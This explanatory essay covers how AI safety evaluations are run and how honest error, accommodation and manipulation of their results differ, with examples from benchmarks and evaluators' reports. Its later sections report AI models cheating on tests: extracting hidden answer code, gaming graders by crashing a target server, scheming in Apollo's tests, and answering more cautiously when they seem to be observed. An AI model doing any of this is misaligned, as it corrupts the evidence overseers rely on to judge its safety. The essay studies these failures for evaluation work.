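# Honest Error and Deliberate Manipulation in AI Safety Evaluations

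## How AI safety evaluations are made and who takes part

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold, to help people judge risk. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, run these tests before releasing a new model and often during training. Outside organisations and government institutes also run some. The results help developers decide whether to put a model on sale, which requests it should refuse and who gets access to it.

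A safety evaluation can miss a real danger or report one that does not exist. The cause may be a tester's mistake, pressure from a deadline or a funder that influenced someone's judgment, or deliberate rigging. The published number can look the same in each case, so it helps to know first how people produce it.

### Kinds of evaluation

A capability test measures what a model can do. In November 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, published their first joint test of a model, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. These scores illustrate the results a capability test produces, but they are two years old and no guide to current models.

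The same exercise included a safeguard test, which measures how well a model's protections hold. The institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get restricted answers out of a model, and some produced "answers that should have been prevented". Readers need both capability and safeguard results, because a capable model that reliably refuses restricted requests poses a different risk from an equally capable one that anyone can jailbreak.

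Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. In July 2026 Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions), published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as the behaviours the team looked for, in comparison with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, the versions of a model saved earlier in its training. The results of such tests depend heavily on the set-up. In an older Apollo study of six models, several schemed when the testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, which is a narrower finding than that several models scheme in general.

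In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A tester might ask for a phishing email, get a refusal, then recast the request as a scene in a novel or a staff training exercise, and continue until the model complies or time runs out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this to penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses instead of following a checklist. It also notes that the outcome depends on the testers' skill. If a red team finds no failures, a more skilled team or one with more time might still find some.

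An audit checks a developer's safety claims and practices against evidence and stated standards, so it examines the company as much as the model. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and count METR's review among the first to reach the lowest. At higher levels, auditors take fewer of the company's statements on trust, but only at the highest could they rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, which would mean that audits cannot yet rule out such deception.

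### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a new model almost ready, and someone has to find out whether it could help a person make a biological weapon.

Evaluators first have to choose a specific question, because "biological weapons" is too broad to test. The tasks might be written questions on virology, a laboratory protocol with faults to find, or a trial in which novices do real laboratory work. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so the choice of task can largely determine the result before anyone runs the test. When a developer runs its own test, its staff choose the tasks. With an outside team, the choice is often shared. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods within risk areas such as the planning of wet-lab experiments. Tests of behaviour involve even more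 choices. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that designing the scenarios "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

The developer then decides, almost alone, which version of the model evaluators receive and how much of it they can examine. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. A team that saw only the early checkpoints would not have tested the product itself. Some evaluators can read a model's raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers, but Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most had only the same access as the public.

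Time can also limit an evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days. According to the standard it was reporting against, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

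Once they have the model, the testers begin elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out its full ability. They decide how hard to try, within the limits of time and access, and this decision can greatly affect the result. In the 2024 government test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed below human experts on questions about biological research, but in some instances beat them once the testers had given it bioinformatics tools. Testers who stop early will underestimate the model. They can also overstate the risk if they work hard to bring out an ability that no plausible attacker would reach.

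Running the test takes computing power and a working test environment, and the people who supply these may not be the people who designed the tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents. Researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for it and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Whoever runs the model decides how many times to repeat each task and how realistic the setting looks to the model. Realism has become a greater concern. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that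 models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. If this pattern holds more widely, models may behave better in a test that looks like one than in ordinary use.

Scoring turns the model's answers into numbers, and the rule for what counts as a success can greatly affect the score. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault in each laboratory protocol it is given. If the rule allows one attempt per protocol, the model will score about 20%. If the rule allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but the first reflects what a casual user would get, and the second what a patient user who can recognise a right answer would get. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to set such rules (what counts as harm, which measures and automatic scorers to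 use) from the lesser role of contributing tasks to a framework that others have set. The developer holds that authority in an in-house test, while an outside evaluator holds it only if the terms of the work let it choose the method.

The analyst must decide what the score means for risk, mostly by choosing what to compare it with. The two institutes compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor, two OpenAI models and, for biology, human experts. The same score would look more alarming if compared with novices' scores instead of experts', and the model would look ordinary next to a stronger rival. The analyst must also judge how far the result applies outside the test, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR is very difficult to establish.

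Developers usually publish their evaluation results in a system card, a document released with the model, and they decide what goes into it. NPR found that details of method were often scant, and Brundage and colleagues found that some cards did not name the outside evaluators. Selective reporting can occur at this step. It means publishing some runs, measures or findings and leaving out others because of what they show. An evaluator that writes its own report may still need the developer's consent to parts of it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

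Last, the developer decides whether to release the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before this decision. If the biology result is worrying, the company can make the model refuse certain requests or postpone the launch. Brundage and colleagues credit testing by the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers dealt with before release. But the company that judges whether the evidence is good enough is also the one a delay would hurt, and Brundage and colleagues also warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

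### The parties

Developers still do much of the testing of their own models. They know those models best, and they have the most to lose from a bad result.

The best-known outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Commercial firms have begun to join them. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

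Among governments, the United Kingdom and the United States have done the most visible testing of AI models before release. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government for tests led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

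Few organisations outside the AI developers carry out safety evaluations. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen worldwide by Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies. Qualified people are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. With so few evaluators, different developers use the same ones, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do with METR, and it may be hard to find a second team to repeat a doubtful test.

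Users, business customers, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on the results of safety evaluations. Most of them never see the model being tested and know the results only from the report.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Outside evaluation is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord*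 adds that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The pledge is therefore closer to an audit of controls than to a promise that outsiders will test every model, and neither article mentions a duty to publish the auditor's findings.

Developers have also begun to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started on these terms, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team had six people. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a similar pilot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's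 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says that its six weeks of privileged access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

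So far, these arrangements do little to help readers who have only the finished report. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Even an evaluator with good access can publish a report that lacks details readers need. When METR published a study of the pace of development inside Anthropic in November 2026, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

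If the biology report states that the model fell short of human experts, readers can't tell from that sentence whether the testers worked on an early checkpoint or never gave the model the right tools. Even readers who find the weak step still don't know the reason for it. SecureBio disclosed that its test of Astra ran a day shorter than agreed, which is more than most reports disclose, but NPR gives no cause. The test could have been cut short by a scheduling mistake, a launch date that nobody was willing to move, or a wish to keep the testers from looking further. Nothing in NPR's account points to the last of these, but the number of days alone could not rule it out.

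## What separates error, accommodation and manipulation

When an evaluation runs short and gives a wrong result, it is an honest error if the cause was a scheduling mistake, accommodation if the cause was pressure from a launch date, and manipulation if someone wanted to stop the testers. Financial auditors and research misconduct investigators already make similar distinctions. Their definitions are a good place to start, although they weren't written with AI in mind.

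### Fraud and error in financial audits

A company's accounts can be wrong because a clerk mistyped a figure or because a manager made one up. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes international rules for auditors, separates these cases by intent in its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). A misstatement comes from fraud if the action behind it was intentional, and from error if it was not. The board defines fraud as an intentional act in which someone uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage.

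Deception is an important part of this definition, because people do many things on purpose that mislead nobody. An evaluator who allows a model ten attempts at each task does so intentionally, which is fine if the report gives the number. The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, has added deception to its basic test. Under its *ISA (Ireland) 240 (Updated December 2018)* (2018), the test was only whether the action was intentional. Under *ISA (Ireland) 240 (Updated October 2024)* (2024), the action must also involve deception.

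Auditors also recognise something between error and fraud, which is the nearest thing in auditing to accommodation. Accounts contain many estimates, and managers can lean the same way in all of them. *ISA 540 (Revised)*, the IAASB's standard on estimates, uses the term "management bias" for a lack of neutrality in preparing information. Auditors have to look for signs of this bias even where each judgment is reasonable on its own, and it is fraudulent where someone intends to mislead.

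### Misconduct and honest error in research

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The definition is in 42 CFR Part 93, a rule for biomedical and behavioural research that its Public Health Service supports. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised the rule for allegations that institutions receive from January 2026. HHS had planned to define honest error as well, but dropped the definition after most of those who commented on it called it unnecessary.

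Investigators therefore have to ask what the researcher knew and intended. Under the rule, people act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of the act, and recklessly if they show "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A finding of misconduct requires at least one of these states of mind and a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community. Such a departure would be hard to show in AI safety evaluation, where practices are new and reports often give few details of method.

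The research institution or HHS must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than not. Accused researchers must prove any affirmative defences, which are separate grounds for escaping a finding, but the rule treats honest error differently. Whoever decides the case must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the institution or HHS has proved misconduct. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), non-binding guidance from the HHS office that oversees these cases, an institution need not disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it, but must consider any evidence there is, whoever supplied it.

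A researcher accused of misconduct does not have to prove honest error, although offering no evidence of it is risky. If the evidence leaves honest error and recklessness equally likely, the institution has failed to prove misconduct. The researcher is then cleared, but the result may still be wrong. Similarly, a failed accusation that an AI developer rigged an evaluation would not be evidence that its model is safe.

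The auditors' rules and the HHS rules differ on motive. Auditors look for deception in pursuit of an advantage. HHS counts omitting data as falsification if the record then no longer represents the research accurately. On a plain reading, a researcher who does this knowingly has committed misconduct even if nobody can show that they wanted to deceive.

### Definitions for AI safety evaluations

Suppose the program that scores a model's biology test marks some correct answers as wrong. The model then looks less able to help someone make a weapon than it is. The people responsible could have produced this result in any of the following ways.

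| Category | Definition | The faulty scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Nobody intended the wrong result and no interest steered it | A tester checks a sample of the scores by hand, and the sample happens to contain no wrongly marked answers |
| Negligence | The evaluator was unaware of the problem but took less care than a competent evaluator would | Nobody checks any scores by hand |
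| Accommodation | Pressure or incentive bent the result toward what an interested party wants, without intent to deceive | A tester who would have double-checked a high score accepts the low one that the company was hoping for |
| Recklessness | Someone was aware of a serious risk that the result was false and went ahead | A colleague warns that the program is rejecting good answers, and the tester publishes without looking |
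| Manipulation | Someone knowingly did something, or left something out, to make the evaluation mislead those who rely on it | The tester confirms the fault and leaves it in place so that the launch can go ahead |

Negligence can still be honest, because a careless tester may believe every number in the report. Hindsight is a poor guide to whether a tester was negligent. When auditors compare a company's old estimates with what happened later, the IAASB does not intend them to question judgments that were appropriate given the information available at the time. Likewise, a new jailbreak invented in June does not make a safeguard test from March negligent.

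Recklessness requires that the person knew of the risk. According to the National Law Review, HHS first proposed to define recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk". That wording would probably cover a tester who took the colleague's warning seriously but made only a hasty check. The final version requires indifference, which is harder to establish if the tester made any real attempt to look. Under both versions, a tester who never thought about the risk was at most careless.

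HHS treats recklessness as misconduct, alongside intentional and knowing acts. In AI evaluation, it's better to separate recklessness from manipulation, because a reckless tester would be content for the result to turn out right, while a manipulator needs readers to believe something false. A tester who is certain that a score is wrong but publishes it to meet a launch deadline is a manipulator, because the launch can go ahead only if readers believe the score, so the tester meets the deadline by misleading them.

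Accommodation can occur together with negligence or recklessness, so it isn't simply a midpoint between error and manipulation. Negligence and recklessness concern how much care people took and what they knew, while accommodation concerns what influenced the result. The tester in the table who accepted the low score may also have been negligent, since a competent evaluator would have checked it.

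People can also move gradually from accommodation to manipulation. The IAASB notes that managers under growing pressure may begin with minor adjustments to assumptions and end up committing serious fraud, and that otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure. Accommodation becomes manipulation when someone realises that the result is misleading and keeps it in order to mislead.

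### Who distorts the result, and in which direction

Several parties handle an evaluation, and they may differ in what they know and intend. A developer could give testers a weakened version of a model and describe it as the final one. The testers would then honestly report a false result that the developer had manipulated. Collusion among several people can likewise make false evidence persuasive to an honest auditor. An investigator therefore has to ask what each party knew, not only whether the evaluation as a whole was honest.

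A developer can also influence a result legitimately. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies defined opportunities to correct factual errors in an auditor's draft and supply missing evidence, under controls that prevent undue influence. They want the auditor to document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see the company's objections and how the auditor handled them. If a conclusion softens between draft and publication, this record would help readers tell whether the company supplied a new fact or only pressured the auditor.

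Distortion can also exaggerate danger. The IAASB's examples of fraud include managers who inflate earnings to get a bank loan and managers who reduce them to save tax. A developer that wants to launch a model has a reason to understate its danger. A developer that wants to impress investors with its model's power may have a reason to overstate the danger, and so may an evaluator whose donors pay for alarming findings or a government that wants to keep out a foreign rival. An inflated score exaggerates the danger in a capability test but hides it in a test of how often a model refuses harmful requests.

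The direction of an error helps to distinguish accommodation from an honest mistake, because accommodation moves a result toward what some party wants. If a developer's error makes its model look more dangerous just before a launch, the wish to launch probably did not cause it. But the developer might have had other reasons to want an impressive score, so the inference depends on how well the developer's interests are known.

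### Four test cases

An evaluator who stops elicitation at a deadline has not necessarily made an error. If the report states that testers had four days and that a longer effort might have brought out more ability, readers can interpret the score properly. The problem arises if the report claims that the model cannot do the task. An evaluator who had good reason to think four days were enough has made an honest error. One who should have known better was negligent, and one who saw scores still rising on the last afternoon and didn't disclose it was at least reckless. If the evaluator came to believe four days were enough because the client was impatient, the result is an accommodation.

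A developer that sets a short deadline so that testers will miss a weakness has manipulated the evaluation, even if the testers do nothing wrong. In an IAASB example, the lead auditor treats managers' undue time pressure and refusal to cooperate as a sign of a possible attempt to conceal fraud. But developers also set short deadlines because they are in a hurry, so a short deadline alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

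**An evaluator looks for bugs only when the model fails.** This case is easy to overlook because each bug may be real and each correction right. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, and bugs in the test reverse one outcome in ten. The test records five successes as failures and five failures as successes, so the score is still 50. The evaluator then examines only the failures and corrects the five that were wrongly recorded. The score rises to 55, which is less accurate than the score before the corrections.

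The IAASB prohibits auditors from designing their checks to favour evidence that supports a figure or to exclude evidence that contradicts it. An AI evaluator can introduce a similar bias by examining failures more closely than successes. This is an accommodation if the evaluator does it because someone wants a high score, and an error of method if no interest is involved and failures simply look more suspicious. It becomes manipulation once the evaluator understands the effect and continues in order to produce it. Closer scrutiny of failures is legitimate when the evaluator wants to know the most a model could do and is looking for obstacles behind each failure, provided that the report presents the score as an upper estimate.

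Suppose an evaluator runs a test ten times to see whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The model passes once and fails nine times, and the evaluator reports only the pass. A model that fails 90% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so one pass is very weak evidence that it is safe. An evaluator who knows about the nine failures and presents the pass as the result has almost certainly manipulated the evaluation. Omitting the failures would also fit HHS's definition of falsification.

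Innocent explanations are possible, but they depend on facts that someone can check. The nine runs might have crashed because of a server fault, in which case the report should mention them and say why they were excluded. Or the writer might have received only one run from a colleague and not known about the others. In that case the writer made an honest error, and the colleague's conduct needs examining instead.

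A developer that knows its safeguards fail in Kiswahili might ask an outside team to test them only in English and sign the report. If the developer means readers to conclude that the safeguards work in general, it has manipulated the evaluation. How to judge the team depends on what it knew. If it never learned of the weakness, it made at most an error, perhaps a negligent one if it failed to ask why the scope was so narrow. If it strongly suspected the reason and signed without asking, it was reckless. If it accepted the limit to keep a good client and persuaded itself that English was what mattered, it accommodated the developer. If it knew about the weakness and helped to hide it, it shares in the manipulation.

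### Whether a true report can manipulate

The evaluator with one passing run might deny manipulation on the grounds that manipulation requires a false statement and every sentence in the report is true, since the model did pass the run described. The conclusion follows from these premises, and every sentence in the report may well be true, but it is disputed whether manipulation requires a false statement.

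There is some case for limiting the charge of manipulation to false statements. Anyone with the records can check whether a statement is true, while intentions are hard to establish. Every report also leaves out most of what happened during testing, so if omission were enough, any evaluator could be charged with manipulation.

But readers also draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. If a report describes one run and mentions no others, readers will reasonably assume that the run was typical or that it was the only one. An evaluator who knows that both assumptions are false, and relies on them, deceives readers as effectively as one who writes that all ten runs passed. Both established definitions cover such omissions, since the IAASB includes intentional omissions in fraudulent reporting and HHS includes omitted results in falsification. A statute on false statements about AI risk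 might require something different.

An omission is manipulation only if it leaves readers with a false belief about something they use the report to decide, and someone left the information out for that purpose. An evaluator may omit trivial details, and may also have good reason to withhold important information. Brundage and colleagues point out that even the questions and answer keys of a biosecurity test may contain information that shouldn't be widely published. The report can withhold them and still state that the model failed.

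A better defense of the narrow-scope report is that a disclosed limit deceives nobody. If the report states plainly that testers used only English, readers can see that it gives no assurance about Kiswahili. This defense is right as far as it goes, and it applies to a great deal of ordinary work, since every evaluation has limits. Even an evaluator with little time or access can avoid misleading anyone by describing those limits clearly.

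Disclosing the limit does not protect the developer in the example, though. Readers who learn that nobody tested the safeguards in Kiswahili will assume that their performance there is unknown, but the developer knows that they fail. A buyer in Nairobi might reasonably accept the risk of an untested safeguard but not of a broken one. Disclosing a limit in an appendix also does little for readers if the headline claims that the model is safe, and whoever wrote the headline probably knows that most people will read it and not the appendix. Disclosure is a valid defence when readers can see the limit and nobody is using it to hide a known result.

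### Whether the distinction matters

Some readers may see little point in these distinctions. If a false result leads a company to release a dangerous model, the danger is the same whether a tester made a mistake or lied. Intent is also hard to establish. The IAASB concedes that auditors find it hard to tell fraud from error where a figure depends on judgment, and most AI evaluations depend on judgment at nearly every step. On this view, people should repeat doubtful tests rather than investigate motives.

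A company that learns its biology result is unreliable should hold the model's release and test again before anyone works out who was to blame. The cause matters when people decide what to do next, because error, accommodation and manipulation have different remedies. A second reviewer or a better scoring program can fix an honest error. Neither will do much about accommodation if the client still sets the deadline and everyone still wants the same answer, so those pressures have to change. Manipulation may require taking the test away from the people who ran it. The IAASB warns that checks that work well for finding error may not find fraud, because fraud can involve elaborate concealment.

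Error, accommodation and manipulation also differ in how likely they are to repeat. If mistakes are independent and equally likely to hide danger or exaggerate it, the chance that five in a row hide it is about 3%. Errors caused by pressure tend to go in the same direction for as long as the pressure lasts. A faulty tool can also repeat its error in one direction, but repairing it stops the error, while a person rigging results can find a new method when the old one fails. This is partly why the Office of Research Integrity advises institutions to establish whether a suspected act was a single occurrence or part of a pattern. When there are many allegations, it also suggests checking whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis.

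The cause also affects how far people should trust the same party's other results. A fault in a scoring program casts doubt on the tests that used it. Accommodation casts doubt on results the party produced under similar pressure, but less on those where it had nothing to gain. Manipulation casts doubt on everything the people involved could have altered, including work that looks sound. Similarly, the IAASB ordinarily treats any fraud by senior managers as significant, whatever the amount, because it can raise concerns about their integrity. If a developer's head of safety deletes one unwelcome run from a minor test, the result may hardly change, but readers would have good reason to ask for the records behind the company's other system cards.

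## How honest errors arise

The best-documented wrong results of 2026 had more mundane causes than a deleted run. A grading program required a function name that nobody had specified, a statistical formula contained an extra term, and someone left a test environment connected to the internet. These errors can happen without anyone wanting a false result, although several of the organisations involved had an interest in the outcome.

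### Faulty questions and graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each drawn from a real bug in open-source software. A model gets the bug report and the code and has to write a fix, which counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after having three experts check each of 1,699 candidate problems. It later re-examined the 138 problems in the set that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported material faults in at least 59.4% of these 138.

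Most of the faults were in the grading. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem didn't specify. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the problem didn't mention. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three, so models often failed after correctly fixing the one described.

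The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. The 82 or so faulty problems are about 16% of the whole set. That is still enough to matter for the strongest models, because the best score at the time was 80.9%, and a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%. On any test, faulty questions make up a larger share of failures as models improve. If 10 questions out of 100 are impossible to pass, they account for a fifth of the failures of a model that scores 50 and two-thirds of the failures of one that scores 85.

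The faulty tests made models look weaker than they were, but OpenAI also found contamination, meaning exposure to the answers during training, which made them look stronger. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, apparently because its training data included the answers. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes.

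The audit has the same weakness as searching for bugs only where the model fails. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often got wrong, it could find good fixes that the tests had rejected but few bad fixes that they had accepted. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same, rather than using the audit to raise its own score.

That advice deserves some suspicion because OpenAI competes on the test it was auditing. A company whose scores have stalled, or whose rivals are ahead, gains when the test loses its standing. In OpenAI's favour, the test problems are public and it named several of the faulty ones, so a rival's engineers can check them. OpenAI also recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in that test were broken too. Criticising a test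 it had recently endorsed looks like candour, but a company that disliked its position on both tests would have done the same.

Expert review can miss many errors when the questions are very hard. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. On 11 May 2026, Epoch posted a warning on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

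Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version of FrontierMath shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, which suggests that the faults had hidden some of it. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a good reason to look for favouritism. But faults that lower scores would normally lower them for OpenAI's models too.

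Automated graders of behaviour can also mislead by measuring something narrower than readers assume. Suppose a program checks a model's actions for secret attempts to sabotage a harmful plan. A model that openly objects to the plan will get the same score as one that does nothing. The score correctly measures secret sabotage, but readers will draw the wrong conclusion if they take it as a measure of whether the model reacted at all. Testers can often catch this mistake by reading a few transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did.

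### Weak elicitation

A tester who fails to bring out a model's full ability makes an error that readers can't see, because the report shows only a low score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff try to avoid this. They first run the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages each step), and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run each task in the main set six times and check whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, while SecureBio had four days with Astra.

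An evaluation can miss an ability even with six attempts per task, because a model with a one-in-five chance of completing a task on each attempt will fail all six about 26% of the time. METR reduces this problem by combining results from many tasks, but a biology test with only a handful of tasks would be more vulnerable to it.

Weak elicitation always lowers a capability score, because a tester can miss an ability the model has but can hardly elicit one it lacks. An honest team that is short of time may therefore underestimate one model after another, producing a record much like that of a team that wanted to please the developers.

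### A mistake in the analysis

METR sums up a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks. The predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is the slope, or how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that its fitting program had wrongly included a penalty on steep slopes, so that all the curves came out slightly too flat.

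Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. If β is 1, its time horizon is 16 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9, the curve falls to 50% more slowly, so the horizon rises to about 18.7 hours. For a weak model that completes 20% of four-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 60 minutes to about 51.

METR's correction on 3 March lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less. The mistake had therefore also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

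METR then looked for other weak points, and most of the reasonable alternatives it tried lowered the estimates for recent models further. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. Other ways of drawing the curve reduce recent horizons by up to 35%. These results suggest that METR's estimates for the best models lean high, but they don't show that its method is wrong, and they generally stay within its very wide margins of uncertainty.

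The main reason for the lean seems to be technical. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so METR has little evidence for estimating the far end of the curve for a model that can already do most of them. METR itself looked for the lean and published it, though someone who believes that evaluators design alarming results for headlines could point to it.

### Scoring choices

Some results depend on a choice with no clearly right answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

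| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The standard rule is defensible because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the rule may understate the model's ability, since the model might have completed the task legitimately if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving the runs out avoids guessing either way, but it removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than a year. Counting the runs as successes makes sense to someone worried about attackers, who won't care whether a model got its result fairly, but it treats exploiting a flaw in METR's test as skill in software engineering.

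METR published all of the figures, though it considered none of them robust. If it had published only the 11.3 hours, a critic who later learned of the cheating could have accused it of shrinking the result to suit OpenAI. Publishing only the 270 hours could have led to accusations of scaremongering. Because METR published every figure, readers who dislike its rule can use another, and nobody can claim that it hid how much the choice of rule mattered. Its headline rule was also its usual one, which makes it less likely that METR picked the rule for its result.

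METR could not determine from the time horizons how dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was, so it relied on other evidence. It judged that the model did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Publishing three time horizons does not protect that judgment from errors in those scores.

### Distortion by the model

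Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, examined tests in which models must hack into a simulated network to find a hidden string of characters. It reported that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

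Those figures count attempts to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheat has inflated one. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the American institute, searched its old transcripts for successful cheats. On one cybersecurity test, models had cheated successfully in at least 4.8% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming and distinguish it from solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer, often on the internet.

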